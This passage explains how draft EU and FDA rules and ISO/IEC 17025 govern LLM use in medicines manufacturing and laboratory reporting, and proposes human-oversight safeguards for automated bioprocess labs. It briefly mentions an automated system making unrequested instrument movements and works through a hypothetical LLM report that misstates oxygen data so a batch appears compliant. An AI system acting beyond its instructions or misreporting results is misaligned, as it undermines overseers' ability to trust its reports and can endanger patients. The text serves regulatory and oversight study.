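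The rules become strict when data are used to decide whether a medicine is fit for sale, or when an accredited laboratory reports results to a customer. The European Union and the United States have each written a text on AI in medicines, but both were still drafts in early December 2026. The binding requirements come from older rules that make a person or department responsible for a result, whatever software helped produce it.

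### Annex 22 and medicines manufacturing in Europe

Medicine manufacturers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making, testing and documenting medicines. The EU's GMP guidelines have numbered annexes on special topics, and a proposed Annex 22 would cover AI. The European Commission and PIC/S, a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, consulted on it in 2025. That consultation is closed, according to the Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*.

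PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* allows only static, deterministic models in critical applications, which are those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model does not keep learning during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. An image classifier with fixed settings that sorts good vials from bad ones could qualify.

The draft states that LLMs "should not be used in critical GMP applications". LLMs often choose their words partly at random, so the same data can produce different reports. Switching off the randomness would probably not help a manufacturer, because the draft excludes LLMs by name. A manufacturer could probably still use an LLM to write an analysis script, then validate the script and run it unchanged. The draft applies to models that learned from data, but a fixed script is ordinary software, so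 the GMP rules on computerised systems cover it.

A deterministic model can still be wrong every time. In the eye study by Wu and colleagues, separate runs repeatedly dropped the same 184 eyes. A model that gives identical outputs on every run would have repeated that error, with no variation to make anyone suspect it. The draft therefore also requires tests on data the developers have not used.

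The draft allows LLMs in non-critical work if qualified and trained staff are responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose. It does not specify how many people should review an output, what they should check or whether they should sign anything.

A manufacturer may test a model that the draft accepts for critical work less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer then has to describe that person's responsibility, monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and keep records of the reviews. For some processes, a person may have to check every output. The draft makes this approach optional for LLMs in non-critical work.

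Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how often its staff make mistakes. If staff misclassify 1% of cases, the manufacturer would have to test the model on about 300 cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that the model's error rate is below 1%.

Reviewers who check AI outputs one at a time can miss patterns across them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that read reports of manufacturing problems and proposed a risk level for each. Each proposal looked reasonable, and the quality team approved them all. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results, they found that one site had never received a "high" rating.

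The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When familiar words such as "sterile" were missing, the model rated problems as low or medium, even though some were serious. This is one consultant's account of one client, but a fermentation laboratory could easily run the same check. If an LLM names acetate as the cause in nearly every report on slow growth, whatever the strain or medium, someone should find out why.

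The ban on LLMs in critical work may not remain in the final text. Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many respondents opposed a categorical ban and preferred rules based on the risk of each use. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency asked experts how reliably guardrails (technical limits on a model's behaviour) can prevent or detect hallucinations, and how much human oversight would still be needed. It also asked whether some critical decisions should stay off limits to generative AI regardless of the safeguards.

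In February 2026 the EMA expected to finish Annex 22 by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. Bhandari confirmed on 4 November that the annex was still a consultation draft.

### The FDA's credibility framework

By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) draft guidance of January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, bases the amount of evidence a company needs on the risk of the particular use. It does not exclude any type of model.

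The framework has seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the risk. It then plans suitable tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

The risk depends on model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious and how likely the harm from a wrong decision would be. The company rates the consequence without considering how it uses the model, so adding safeguards can lower the influence but not the consequence.

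The FDA gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a model alone determines which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation for 24 hours. An error could leave someone at home with a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision are both high, so the risk is high.

In the second example, a model examines images of every vial to check how full it is. A wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. This independent measurement lowers the model's influence, so the overall risk is medium.

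The vial example suggests that, under the framework, a human reviewer who measures the vials adds evidence, while one who only reads the model's report and finds it convincing adds very little. On this reading, a reviewer's signature alone should not lower the risk rating. The draft doesn't discuss that case, but the experiments on automation bias support the same conclusion.

The framework does not cover drug discovery, or uses that only save work, such as drafting a regulatory submission, provided they do not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. It would therefore probably not cover an LLM that turns finished conclusions into readable paragraphs, but it could cover one that interprets the results, even if both produce the same kind of report.

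The guidance is not final either. The FDA's page marks it "Not for implementation", a government portal still listed it as a draft in late July 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not legal duties. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departures of the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer have made the pace of its AI policy uncertain. Readers looking for the guidance may also need to search for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the FDA (2026).

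The FDA can act against careless use of AI under its existing rules. On 2 April 2026 it sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug manufacturer that had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. Outsourced Pharma (2026) describes this as the first FDA warning letter with a separate section on the misuse of AI.

In a passage quoted in AGG's *Won't Get Fooled Again*, the FDA told the company that it must review AI-generated documents to make sure they are accurate and comply with GMP. The FDA based this on 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes a company's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) said the letter does not mean the agency opposes AI. The case concerned documents rather than the interpretation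 of data, but a company would find it hard to argue that an AI-written conclusion about a batch needs less review than an AI-written procedure.

### Opinions and interpretations under ISO/IEC 17025

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against it, and customers use accreditation as evidence of competence. The standard is not a law, and it binds a laboratory only for the activities in its accredited scope.

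The standard treats interpretation as a separate activity from measurement. European Accreditation's *The Assessment and Accreditation of Opinions and Interpretations using EN ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) quotes the main clauses. When a laboratory expresses opinions and interpretations, it must

- ensure that only personnel authorised for this purpose release them
- document the basis for them
- base them on the results from the tested item
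- identify them clearly as opinions and interpretations
- keep a record if it gives them to the customer in a conversation.

European Accreditation defines an opinion or interpretation as a statement that goes beyond the result itself and relies on professional judgement. In one of its examples, a laboratory measures nitrogen and microbial activity in soil and compares them with a table of values for a crop. "The soil meets the criteria" is a statement of conformity, because it only applies fixed limits. "The field can probably support this crop for another two years" is an opinion. *LAB 13 Guidance on the Application of ISO IEC 17025*, published by the UK's accreditation body, UKAS, makes the same distinction.

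Explanations and recommendations in a generated report are therefore opinions and interpretations. A comparison that only checks a result against a fixed limit is a statement of conformity, but "the new medium raised biomass" is an interpretation because it attributes the difference to the medium.

Neither the standard nor European Accreditation's guidance mentions LLMs. But the standard allows only authorised personnel to release an interpretation, so the natural reading is that an LLM may draft one and a person must decide to issue it. That person also needs a documented basis for the interpretation, such as the oxygen log and the glucose readings, and a model having written it would not be enough. On that reading, an accredited laboratory could not let a chatbot explain results to customers on its own, even if it saved every conversation.

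The guidance also gives an example of an interpretation that goes too far. A laboratory tests the strength of one metal bolt and concludes that the factory's process is well controlled. European Accreditation rejects this conclusion because a test of one bolt is not reliable evidence about the process. An LLM could easily make a similar claim about a fermentation process after one successful run.

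The guidance recommends keeping records of the qualifications, experience in the field, continuing training and past work of staff who issue interpretations. Laboratories should also be able to show that different qualified people reach consistent conclusions from the same results. A laboratory that uses LLM drafts could extend this test by giving some reviewers the data alone and others the data with a draft. If reviewers agree mainly because they repeat the draft, their agreement is not evidence of competence.

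### Safeguards proposed for bioprocess laboratories

A research laboratory outside these rules can choose its own safeguards. Helleckes and colleagues propose three safeguards for automated laboratories that develop or run biological processes. Their scale of autonomy runs from 0 (people do everything) to 5 (an independent AI scientist), and they place most bioprocess automation at levels 1 and 2. They expect the most practical laboratories in the near future to combine automation with continued human oversight, because some processes are impossible or too expensive to automate and others could be unsafe without supervision.

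The first safeguard is a set of decision tiers that specify when the system may act and when it may only suggest. For example, a laboratory could let software adjust the stirring speed within set limits but require a scientist to approve a new medium. The tier should depend on the consequences of a mistake, because an LLM's output can sound equally confident about both decisions.

The second is a compulsory human check whenever a measurement falls outside its expected range. The width of that range affects how often normal runs trigger a check. The fermentation table has 24 values, and if each had an independent 5% chance of falling outside its range in a normal run, about 71% of normal runs would trigger at least one check. Widening the ranges to three standard deviations on either side of the mean would reduce this to about 6%, but the software would also miss more real problems.

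A range check, whatever its limits, would not catch a wrong explanation of normal-looking data, such as the claim that acetate slowed the fermentation. A laboratory can improve the check by having software also test relations between measurements. For example, the software could flag that dissolved oxygen at 8 h was much higher than expected from the biomass, but a scientist would still have to work out why.

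The third safeguard is an activity log that records what the instruments measured, what the system proposed and what it did. Such a log would have revealed the unrequested tip movements in the microscope experiments. A laboratory could also record which explanations the model generated and why the reviewer accepted one, to make interpretations easier to check. Helleckes and colleagues want the logs to meet regulatory requirements, which would help a company that later moves a process from research into production.

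These are proposals in a review article, which reports no experiment on how many errors they prevent.

### One fermentation report used in three ways

Suppose an LLM's report on the first fermentation in the earlier example falsely states that acetate inhibited growth from 6 h and that dissolved oxygen never fell below 74%. The laboratory could file the report as an internal note, use it to choose the next experiment, or use it when deciding whether to release a batch of medicine.

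The table shows a suitable review for each use. "Required" marks steps that existing EU or US medicines law requires, and "recommended" marks steps that follow from the drafts, the proposals and the evidence on errors. The first two columns assume research outside GMP.

| | Internal note | Next experiment | Release of a production batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The scientist who ran the fermentation (recommended) | The same scientist, plus a second one if the experiment is costly or hazardous (recommended) | The quality control unit in the US; a Qualified Person, supported by quality staff, in the EU (required) |
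| What they must see | The report and the data file (recommended) | Also the full oxygen log, the inoculum record, earlier replicate runs and at least one rival explanation (recommended) | The production and test records, including any departures from the approved process (required); the LLM's prompt, code and output (recommended) |
| What they sign | No signature; a label that states who has checked the note, or that nobody has (recommended) | Approval of the experimental plan before the robots start (recommended) | The decision to release or reject the batch in the US; the batch certification in the EU (required) |

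Software should check the numbers before any of these reviews, so that people can spend their time on the explanation.

A wrong explanation in an internal note does little harm while it stays in a notebook. The danger is that a person or another LLM later finds the note and treats the explanation as an established result. A label such as "AI draft, explanation not checked" reduces that risk and takes almost no effort to add. Under the draft of Annex 22, a qualified person would also be responsible for the note if it concerned a non-critical part of medicines manufacturing.

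If the scientist accepts the acetate explanation, the obvious next step is to reduce the glucose so that the cells make less acetate. But the culture had stopped growing because it ran out of glucose, so halving the glucose to 5 g/L would lower the biomass to about 2.4 g/L at the same yield. The experiment would waste a day and might seem to show that the strain grows poorly. A scientist who plots the oxygen log beside the glucose readings before approving the plan has a good chance of preventing this.

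A laboratory that uses decision tiers could let the LLM suggest this experiment but not start it, though it might relax that rule for cheap experiments. When robots run hundreds of small cultures at once, a person cannot study every one, and an automatic control culture with extra glucose could test the explanation more reliably than a person quickly reading the report.

Medicines regulations do not require approval of ordinary research experiments. However, the FDA lists selecting manufacturing conditions among the uses of AI that can support regulatory decisions. If a company later used these experiments to justify its production process to the FDA, the draft framework could apply. The company would then benefit from having kept the logs and approvals from the start.

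Suppose the culture makes a protein medicine, and the approved process requires dissolved oxygen to stay above 50% throughout. The probe log shows a minimum near 40%, but the LLM's report gives a minimum of 74%, so the batch appears to comply. The manufacturer has to investigate the drop below 50% before it can release the batch, even if the protein later turns out to be unharmed.

A reviewer who compared the report only with the six samples would find no error. The quality staff therefore need the continuous log, and a fixed program should compare the log's minimum with the limit. In the US, a second person must also sign that they have reviewed the laboratory's original test records for accuracy and completeness. In the EU, the Qualified Person may rely on colleagues to review records but remains responsible for certifying the batch.

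It is less clear whether the LLM may write the summary at all. Under the draft of Annex 22, that would depend on whether the use is critical. A manufacturer could argue that it is not critical if the quality staff decide from the original records and use the summary only as a guide to them. But if they rely on the sentence about oxygen, an error in it could directly affect product quality, and the draft would rule out the LLM.

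Under the FDA's draft, the consequence of a wrong release is high in either case. If the LLM's report were the main evidence, the model's influence would also be high, and so would the risk. An automatic comparison with the probe log and independent tests of the protein would lower that influence and could reduce the risk to medium, as in the vial example.

If the manufacturer sends a sample of the protein to an outside laboratory accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory can issue a statement of conformity reporting whether the sample meets the agreed limits. If its report also explains an unusual result, accreditation requires an authorised person at the laboratory to release the explanation and document the basis for it. The laboratory could not conclude from one sample that the fermentation had been under control, because it would not know that the oxygen had fallen to 40% and recovered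 over 20 minutes.
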